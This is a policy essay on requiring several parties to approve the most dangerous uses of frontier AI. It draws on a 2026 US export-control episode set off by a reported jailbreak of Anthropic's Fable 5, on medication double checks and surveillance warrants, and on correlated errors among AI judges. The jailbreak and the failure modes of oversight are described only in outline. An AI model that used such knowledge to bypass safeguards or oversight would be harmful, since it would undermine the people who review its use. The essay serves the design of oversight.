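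A chip lock could in principle restrict the use of open models, because it controls the hardware whichever model it runs. But many open models need only a few machines, so a rule for large computing jobs wouldn't cover them. Buterin's lock would also exempt ordinary consumer hardware.

Chips that companies have already bought don't contain the lock. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider adding hardware to existing machines and changing their firmware (the built-in software that operates a chip) or other software. Owners would have to let someone fit the hardware or install the update, and those who most needed restraining would be the most likely to refuse. Regulators might not know where all the chips were. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reported in 2024 that US limits on chip exports were hard to enforce and that analysts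 expected substantial smuggling.

If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked chips' share of it would fall to an eighth after three years. But those chips could do more as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given performance fell to a third each year, as in Stix and colleagues' rough calculation, after three years a company could use its old chips to train a model that would once have needed 27 times as many. A government that wanted locks on most of the relevant hardware would therefore have to require them years before the models that justified them existed.

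## The US government as a second approver in 2026

Divided keys and locked chips are still proposals or prototypes, but a government can make a company wait for approval by threatening to punish it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Officials also delayed an OpenAI release that month. These episodes are the closest real cases to a frontier developer needing another institution's consent.

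### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set out the official policy. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, would decide which models the framework covered, with the help of a classified test. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The Commerce Department would only be consulted, although its testing body, CAISI, already examined models for developers.

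According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines. The final order ruled this out. Under one clause, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court.

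On paper, the government would only give advice. A developer could ignore the framework and release its model, and a release would also go ahead if officials never replied.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strict filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a few Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work.

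Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its account appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. It threatened civil and criminal penalties. It also covered "deemed exports", which occur when someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so foreigners in the country lost access along with customers abroad, as did Anthropic's own foreign employees.

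HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no reason for applying them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence came from a report by researchers at Amazon. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, says that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that it made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

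Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much less alarming account. It says the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If so, attackers could still get everything in the report from other models after Fable 5 was switched off. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the administration says the company did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

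Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

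By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to give officials earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic presents the rest as its own proposals. But a company that needs a licence can't easily refuse such requests, and this problem arises whenever a single approver has a veto.

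While the licence requirement lasted, it was authorisation in the full sense, because foreigners could not use the models unless the department granted a licence. Anthropic could also have declined to offer them, so each side had a veto, as under a 2-of-2 rule. But the requirement covered only foreigners, and Anthropic's American executives could still use the unrestricted variant for any lawful purpose of their own, so the controls did nothing about abuse of power by insiders.

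### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model got similar treatment without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Lutnick, who had spoken to OpenAI's Sam Altman the day before, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

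About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman said that extensive testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site.

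CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

A White House official disputed the report. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. This may have been legally correct, since no published order required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI treated what was formally advice as a condition. It had just seen a competitor lose its best models within hours, and Tom's Hardware reports a source's claim that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval.

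The informality left OpenAI with less protection than Anthropic, which had a signed letter it could have shown to a judge. OpenAI had a request, followed by a clearance that the White House denied giving.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026). Yet Forlini (2026) reported that companies met officials the next day to review the "current draft". Two days after that, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

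It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Accounts differ on whether this amounted to formal review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes the administration as approving each release of the latest models, while the White House describes the testing as voluntary. No public document establishes a mandatory review by the Commerce Department from August onwards. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, and Commerce has only a supporting role. But Commerce also has the export-control power it used against Anthropic, which doesn't depend on the framework. HSF Kramer therefore warns that a developer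 takes a significant risk by not participating.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls that monitor what their models can do, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

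None of this gives an outsider a binding say. An external auditor could find that a company's controls had failed, but the company would decide whether to delay its next model. The board can stop a release, but it is part of the company. Nobody can enforce the audit either, because the promise is "morally binding". Londono (2026) welcomes the document as a route to self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

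Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Legal force would make the audits compulsory, but it would create a second approver only if the law also made a company wait for the auditor's consent.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the party withholding consent. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and HSF Kramer describes its general position as seeking access for all "lawful government purposes". In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products. The two sides then fought over the designation in federal court.

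Anthropic's veto worked in a narrow sense, because the government did not make the company drop its conditions. But by refusing, Anthropic lost a large customer and spent months in litigation, and the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. A single company's refusal cannot prevent a use if a competitor will supply a comparable model.

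If the government can treat a supplier that sets conditions as a security risk, it could do the same to an outside approver of military AI that holds part of a model's key and can stop the model from running. Such an approver would need a law that protects its power to refuse the government and its funding if it does.

The dispute also makes the June export controls harder to judge, because the government was already in court with Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5. No public evidence shows that the restriction was retaliation, but the government gave no reasons in its letter, so outsiders have little basis for ruling it out.

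### The record as a two-party scheme

The table applies five ordinary tests of fair procedure to the government's role in model releases.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | None; the threshold may be classified |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, then weeks of technical talks and CAISI tests | CAISI tests and meetings with OpenAI | Up to 30 days' early access, if the developer offers it |
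| Reasons | None in the first letter; a brief finding of adequate safeguards in the second | Given mainly by unnamed sources | Unknown |
| Deadline | Reportedly 90 minutes for Anthropic; none for the government | None published | No published deadline for an answer |
| Appeal | Anthropic could apply for a licence or sue, but chose to negotiate | No formal decision to appeal against | The order creates no enforceable rights |

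The government did best on evidence. CAISI examined both companies' models, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards, both old and new, were extraordinarily strong. That finding is useful, but it raises the question of why the controls were necessary, which a written decision could have answered.

The June order may have been a false refusal. It is hard to be certain without the government's evidence, but the known facts suggest that the reported jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. The order harmed many people who had no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. In the grid example, the power company's engineers would have lost the model halfway through their search. After 26 June they could have resumed with Mythos 5 only if the company was on Lutnick's list,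 and there was no published rule for getting onto it.

Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to approve GPT-5.6. Involving several agencies may have caught some technical mistakes, but they all answered to the same president, so they counted as one approver rather than several independent ones.

### The case that it was unlawful or arbitrary licensing

An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the June order. The administration would have needed either an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The article predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing.

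The Commerce Department avoided that objection by relying on export-control law, so the legal question became what that law covers. The Cato Institute (2026) cited research that raised significant doubts about whether the provisions were meant to cover AI models. Earlier controls had mostly concerned chips and other computing hardware. A customer with hosted access never receives the weights, so it is less clear that anything has been exported. Anthropic did not ask a court to settle the question, and the department lifted the controls less than a week after news of Legion's lawsuit.

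Even a lawful power can be used arbitrarily. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the previous administration, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks that PYMNTS reproduces from Politico. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. An administration could secretly approve one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Nothing suggests that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because neither the standards nor the list of partners is public.

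The Center for American Progress opposes the administration but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its complaint about sole control also fits the argument for multi-party authorisation, which is meant to apply whoever is president.

### The case that security required it

Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's hacking capabilities behind its filters, and Anthropic had said publicly that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous capabilities. An official who heard on 12 June that researchers had got past the filters could not have known within hours whether they had found a minor gap or a universal jailbreak. The harm from an attack on a hospital or a power grid may be irreversible, whereas a model can be switched back on after a few days.

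Officials were worried about foreign governments as well as ordinary criminals. A Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman mentions concern that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse such models. A source told Axios that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because its capability was "Mythos-like". Congress had passed no law for such cases, and the framework ordered on 2 June was not due for another two months. Waiting for a better process would have left the decision with the companies.

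This is a good argument for a short emergency halt but a weaker one for what followed, because the government could have examined Amazon's report and given written reasons within a few days. A restriction based on nationality also fit the problem poorly, since a foreign spy could use an American's account and an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. It protected against both only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality and shut everyone out. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban chaotic but accepted that the government had to get involved.

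### Proposals for review set in law

Anthropic complained about the June order but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for every frontier developer.

The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Congress might also be able to override a restriction. These protections would apply whatever legal authority the government used, so officials could not avoid them by going back to export controls. The proposal would give the government the power to block a model rather than authorise it, but a court or Congress could then check the government's refusal, which nobody did in June.

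Any such law would need criteria for when to act. Anthropic has begun drafting some for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. Anthropic has just lost 19 days of business and has an obvious interest in a scale that gives that result, so an independent body should set the final version. The questions are still reasonable, and officials could have answered them in the June letter without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

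Two other proposals would improve the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure would help with power that builds up inside a company, which none of the government's 2026 interventions addressed, though it would not stop anything by itself.

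One way to combine these ideas would be to let an agency halt a release for 14 days after making a written finding based on published criteria. The developer could see the evidence, in a closed court if necessary. The government could still react within hours, but the halt would end automatically unless a second body, whose members the president could not dismiss, agreed to extend it.

That would still leave the government's own uses of AI without a second approver. A law could also require outside consent for the most dangerous of those uses, but it would have to overcome the position of the Pentagon, which in February refused to accept even two restrictions from its own supplier.

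## Testing a scheme and recognising failure

A law that required outside consent for a government's most dangerous uses of AI would still need someone to check that each approval followed a real review. Five institutions could sign every permit without reading the applications, and the scheme would still seem to the public to be working. Nobody appears to have run such a scheme for frontier AI, so the evidence on how well second approvals work comes from other fields, mainly hospitals and surveillance warrants.

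### A request from start to finish

Suppose a national cyber agency wants to use an unrestricted variant of a frontier model for 14 days to look for flaws in the software that hospitals use for patient records and drug orders. The approvers in the country's 3-of-5 scheme are a retired judge appointed by the legislature, the government's safety institute, the hospital regulator, a nonprofit evaluator funded by an industry levy, and an allied country's safety institute. Neither the agency nor the developer can vote on the request, and at least one approval must come from outside the government.

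In its application, the agency names the software, the six engineers who will use the model, the isolated machines they will work on and the people who will receive the list of flaws. It requests up to 2,000 chip-hours of computing. As evidence, it attaches the software maker's written consent, a plan of the test network and tests in which the public model refused to build the exploits needed to confirm a flaw. The approvers also gather their own evidence. The evaluator inspects the network, and the regulator calls the software maker.

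Each approver records a provisional vote before seeing anyone else's. The judge and the safety institute approve. The evaluator refuses because a maintenance line connects the test network to a working hospital. The regulator refuses until the agency promises to report serious flaws to the software maker within 24 hours. The allied institute refuses because it thinks seven days would be enough.

With only two approvals, the request cannot go ahead. The agency disconnects the line and accepts the 24-hour condition. After a second inspection, the evaluator and the regulator change their votes, bringing the total to four approvals. The allied institute still refuses, and its reasons go on file.

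The four approvers sign a permit that specifies the variant's digital fingerprint, the machines, the conditions and the expiry date. The key service then releases the key to those machines, and the software logs what the engineers ask the model. On the fourteenth day the software stops receiving the confirmations it needs and erases the key. A month later, reviewers who had no vote on the request find that the engineers discovered 23 flaws, all in the first six days. The allied institute was right about the permit's length, and the next permit of this kind should be shorter.

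| Record | What it would prove to an inspector | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Application | What the agency asked for, and when | Whether the agency told the truth |
| Evidence file | What the approvers could have read, and what they gathered themselves | Whether they read it |
| Provisional and final votes | Who approved, who changed their mind and what reasons they gave | Whether anyone put pressure on them in private |
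| Conditions | What the agency agreed to | Whether it complied |
| Permit | That enough approvers signed for this variant, these machines and these dates | Whether they understood the request |
| Activity log | What the engineers asked the model and how much computing they used | Anything they did on other machines |
| Expiry record | That the approved software reported erasing the key on time | Whether another copy exists, or whether someone forged the machine's attestation |
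| Review | Whether the use matched the permit and did any good | Harm that appears later |

The permit is the hardest record to forge, but it shows only that the approvers agreed, not whether they considered the request carefully. Hospitals have had the same difficulty with the second signature on a drug chart, which does not prove that the signer checked the drug properly.

### Double checks in hospitals

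Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse says something like "that's five milligrams, isn't it?", the check is primed, and the second nurse is more likely to arrive at five milligrams.

In 2016, observers in a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do it independently. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of these doses, or 1%, and a primed check for 92.5%. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting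 any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers found no significant benefit from double-checking. The checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

The results were better where the second check was optional. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for unchecked doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have doubts of their own. But because the nurses chose which doses to check, those doses may have differed in other ways. If the first explanation is right, it is another reason to require several approvals for only a short list of uses.

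Other research is thin and mixed. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three showed a significant reduction in errors, one showed none, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That is fair, because the Sydney nurses did too few independent checks to show whether they worked.

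*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. A second checker who caught nine in ten of the errors the first missed would have reduced the rate by 90%.

In simulations, researchers can plant errors and see who notices. In a randomised trial with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses, 7 of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs told to use a single check. The second check helped, but two-thirds of the pairs using it still missed the errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports that teams working under pressure made 29 errors that the double check could have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these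 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined what affects whether nurses follow double-checking rules. Nurses skipped or weakened the check for reasons that included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check was unnecessary. The review also warns that a recorded check may not have been independent. Approvers of AI uses would face most of the same pressures. Sealed provisional votes keep them from priming one another, but all five still begin with the applicant's own account of the request, which can also prime them.

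### The surveillance court

Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hear only from the government, so they depend heavily on its account. An agency that wants to monitor a suspected spy inside the United States generally needs the approval of senior officials and then of a judge. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the government filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved at least some surveillance in all of them, modifying the orders in eight.

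The same letter includes a second count, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which starts from proposed applications and makes the court look less like a rubber stamp. Judges changed or refused 39% of the 257 proposed applications: they modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. They granted the other 157 as proposed.

The counts differ because most of the argument takes place before the final application is submitted. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the process to the Senate. The government normally submits a draft at least a week ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff questions the government about it and writes an analysis for the judge, who forms a preliminary view. The staff pass this view on to the government, which can then add information, amend the application or drop it. If the government drops a draft after being warned of an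 unfavourable view, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts it as denied, while the Justice Department doesn't count it at all.

Walton reported that the court's questions or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters submitted between July and September 2013. Texas Public Radio (2013) said his letters could be read as showing a court that pushed back on applications, or one that worked "hand in glove" with government lawyers, whom its staff met as often as two or three times a week. Vladeck, a legal scholar quoted by the technology news site CIO, called the 24.4% figure "practically useless" unless one knew what kind of changes the court had asked for.

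The official definitions support that objection, because an order counts as modified whether the judge adds a reporting requirement or changes the target of the surveillance. Walton acknowledged that it can be a "judgment call" whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The modification rate therefore shows that judges don't sign every application as submitted, but it doesn't show how many bad applications they stop.

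Better evidence comes from checking the applications against the facts. The Justice Department's Inspector General (2021) audited 29 applications the court had approved in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. The FBI is supposed to keep a file with support for every factual statement it makes to the court. After the auditors' first findings, the department told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and judged four of the errors material. The auditors also found more than 200 other statements that the files did not adequately support, although the FBI and the department later found support elsewhere.

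Most of these errors might not have changed a judge's mind. But the judges could not have found many of them by reading more carefully, and neither could four more judges with the same papers. In the hospital request, for example, the plan of the test network might have left out the maintenance line, and the evaluator would have found it only by visiting.

Britain's system is closer to multi-party authorisation. For the most intrusive powers, a minister or senior official decides to issue a warrant and an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve it. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioners refused eight of 3,036 warrants to interfere with particular devices, which includes hacking them, and one of 3,059 warrants to intercept particular communications. Across all the powers they review, they refused 13 applications and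 asked for outside clarification in 93 cases, after which most applicants supplied enough information or revised the request. As in the United States, a low refusal rate is hard to interpret.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

Each statistic that suggests approvers have stopped doing their job also has an innocent explanation, so no single one is proof. An inspector can use these statistics to decide where to investigate.

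| Failure | Visible sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine approval | Approvers spend a few minutes on long applications | The request renews one they know well | Whether they can explain the decision and its risks |
| Collusion | Two approvers' votes always match | Most requests are easy, and both read the same evidence | Their provisional votes on requests that divided the others |
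| Capture | Approvers depend on the applicant for money, appointments or future jobs | The approver is independent in practice | Whether it still refuses and criticises the applicant |
| Obstruction | Refusals arrive without reasons | The reasons are secret | Sealed reasons that the inspector can read |
| Overuse of the emergency route | A growing share of requests are urgent | There is a real crisis | Whether each case met the definition of an emergency |
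| Activity outside the scheme | Computing use has no matching permit | The machines were doing ordinary work | The data centre's own records |

Short reviews are easy to detect. An approver who signs four minutes after opening a 200-page file has had just over a second for each page. Matching votes are harder to interpret. Two approvers who each refused a fifth of requests for unrelated reasons would agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Honest approvers will agree more often than that because they read the same evidence. Perfect agreement over several years is more suspicious if it includes cases on which all the other approvers disagreed with one another.

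The British commissioners show why dependence is a warning sign but not proof of failure. The Home Secretary sets their budget, and cut it by about 4% for 2025/26 while demand for their work was rising. Yet they also inspect the Home Office, and in their 2024 report they called its lack of a full plan for replacing an ageing interception system "unacceptable". When the Foreign Secretary refused to show them certain documents in July 2024, the first such refusal by any public authority, the commissioner formally demanded them under his legal powers. A new Foreign Secretary released the documents in September. An approver without those powers might have had to decide without seeing the documents.

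Requiring written reasons makes obstruction easier to identify. The American surveillance court must state its reasons in writing when it denies a final application, whereas the Commerce Department gave no reasons when it restricted Anthropic's models.

Some public bodies in Britain have also overused a fast route recently. Police and other public bodies can mark a request for communications data, such as records of who called whom, as urgent enough to need an answer within six hours. The share of requests marked urgent in this way more than doubled from 2019, reaching 25% in April 2024. IPCO found that some bodies were misusing the urgent grade, which delayed routine requests. It raised this with them, and the share fell to 18% by November. If an AI scheme published its monthly figures, outsiders could see a similar rise, though they would need the later reviews to tell misuse from a real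 increase in attacks.

### A test programme

Waiting for these signs is risky, because a scheme that receives few dangerous requests could appear to work for years. Testers can submit dangerous requests of their own. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the bodies that license radioactive materials in this way. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented empty premises and applied for licences. Two of the companies got no licence because officials questioned them closely during site inspections. The third got one because the official accepted its assurances without examining key parts of the business. The investigators then used that licence to get commitments from sellers to supply a more dangerous total quantity of material than it was meant to allow.

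The regulators responded with training in how to inspect applicants. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the investigators returned in 2020 with five shell companies to test whether the earlier fixes had worked. But a draft rule to tighten the checks on licences did not go ahead, because the NRC's commissioners split two to two on it in March 2024. A scheme for AI should specify in advance who has to act on a failed test, and by when.

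Planted requests to use an AI model should come from a body that neither applies for permits nor votes on them. The key service would have to recognise any permits granted in the test and withhold the key, so that a mistake in the test could not lead to a real run. The testers should also include legitimate requests, because otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

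A good result can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the testers plant 30 dangerous requests and the scheme refuses all of them. If the true rate of false approval is *r*, and the results are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *r*)<sup>30</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 9.5%

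The scheme could therefore still be approving almost one dangerous request in ten. If it approved one in twenty, it would still get through the test with no false approvals about 21% of the time. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the testers would need 299 planted requests and no false approvals. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like the ones they had thought of.

Examining individual votes yields more information from the same test. Thirty requests to five approvers produce 150 provisional votes. If each approver wrongly approved 10% of dangerous requests, independently of the others, about 15 votes would be wrong, and only two or three of the 30 requests would receive more than one wrong vote. If the wrong votes were concentrated on the same few requests, the approvers would be making the same mistakes, even if no request had yet received the three approvals it needed.

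Drills would test what happens when an approver is unreachable or under threat. In one, an approver becomes unreachable for a day without warning. The testers check whether the deputy takes over, whether urgent requests still get an answer and whether anyone relaxes the rules to save time. In another, an approver reports through a private channel that someone has threatened them. A signature made under threat looks the same as a willing one, so the scheme has to suspend that approver's vote and bring in a deputy without alerting the person who made the threat.

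Inspectors should also regularly compare the permits with the key service's list of key releases and the data centre's own measurements of computing use. In the hospital example, the permit allows 2,000 chip-hours. If the data centre recorded 2,350 on those machines, the agency would have to explain the extra 350. A run with no permit would be more serious. Inspectors should ask about permits with no recorded use too, because the work may have taken place somewhere else.

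In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) asked British intelligence agencies to review their USB sticks, laptops and similar devices. MI5 and GCHQ could not find a considerable number of devices that might have held secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed weak records of who had received each device and whether they had returned it. For AI, reconciliation would cover only the data centres that report to the inspector, so it could not rule out a copy of the model running elsewhere.

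The public cannot see most of these records, but it could see the totals. US law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* to give the number of applications that the surveillance court receives, grants, modifies and denies each year. An AI scheme could publish the same figures, along with:

- drafts that applicants withdrew after an approver raised concerns;
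- emergency approvals, and how many the later review found unjustified;
- the typical review time for each kind of request;
- the results of planted requests, including the upper bound on the error rate;
- computing use that inspectors could not match to a permit.

Definitions should stay the same from year to year. The two American counts of orders modified by the same court for 2025 were eight and 82, because they started counting at different points.

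### AI systems as reviewers

Approvers could use AI to read far more than their staff have time for. A model could compare a 200-page application with earlier ones, look for unsupported statements and search the logs of a project with thousands of requests. In the hospital example, it might find a discrepancy between the network plan and a maintenance invoice. IPCO began looking for uses of AI in its own work in late 2024, but says it will not hand over decisions to AI.

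Having several AI systems vote would add much less protection than having the same number of independent voters, because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and calculated that it was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

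Errors overlap most within one developer's family of models. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured how closely the errors of 21 AI judges matched when they labelled products for online shops. The average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, where 1 means identical errors and 0 means unrelated ones. By the same method, five judges from one family would count as about 1.6 independent votes, and five from different families as about 2.1. The full panel still did better than any single judge.

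Using models from different developers only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

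The most extreme figure comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three models are now old, and none of these studies asked AI to judge dangerous requests. But if errors do become more alike as models improve, newer AI reviewers may make the same mistakes more often than the models in these studies did.

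AI reviewers may also favour applications drafted with a model from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured answers from their own family. If the cyber agency drafted its application with one company's model, an approver should avoid using that company's model to assess it. Applicants would therefore have to disclose which AI tools they had used.

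It would be safer to have AI look for problems and leave the votes to people. The approvers should read the main evidence and record a provisional view before seeing the AI's findings, since a confident summary could prime them as a colleague's answer primes a nurse. Testers could run the planted requests with and without AI help to see whether the AI improves the approvers' decisions or only speeds them up.
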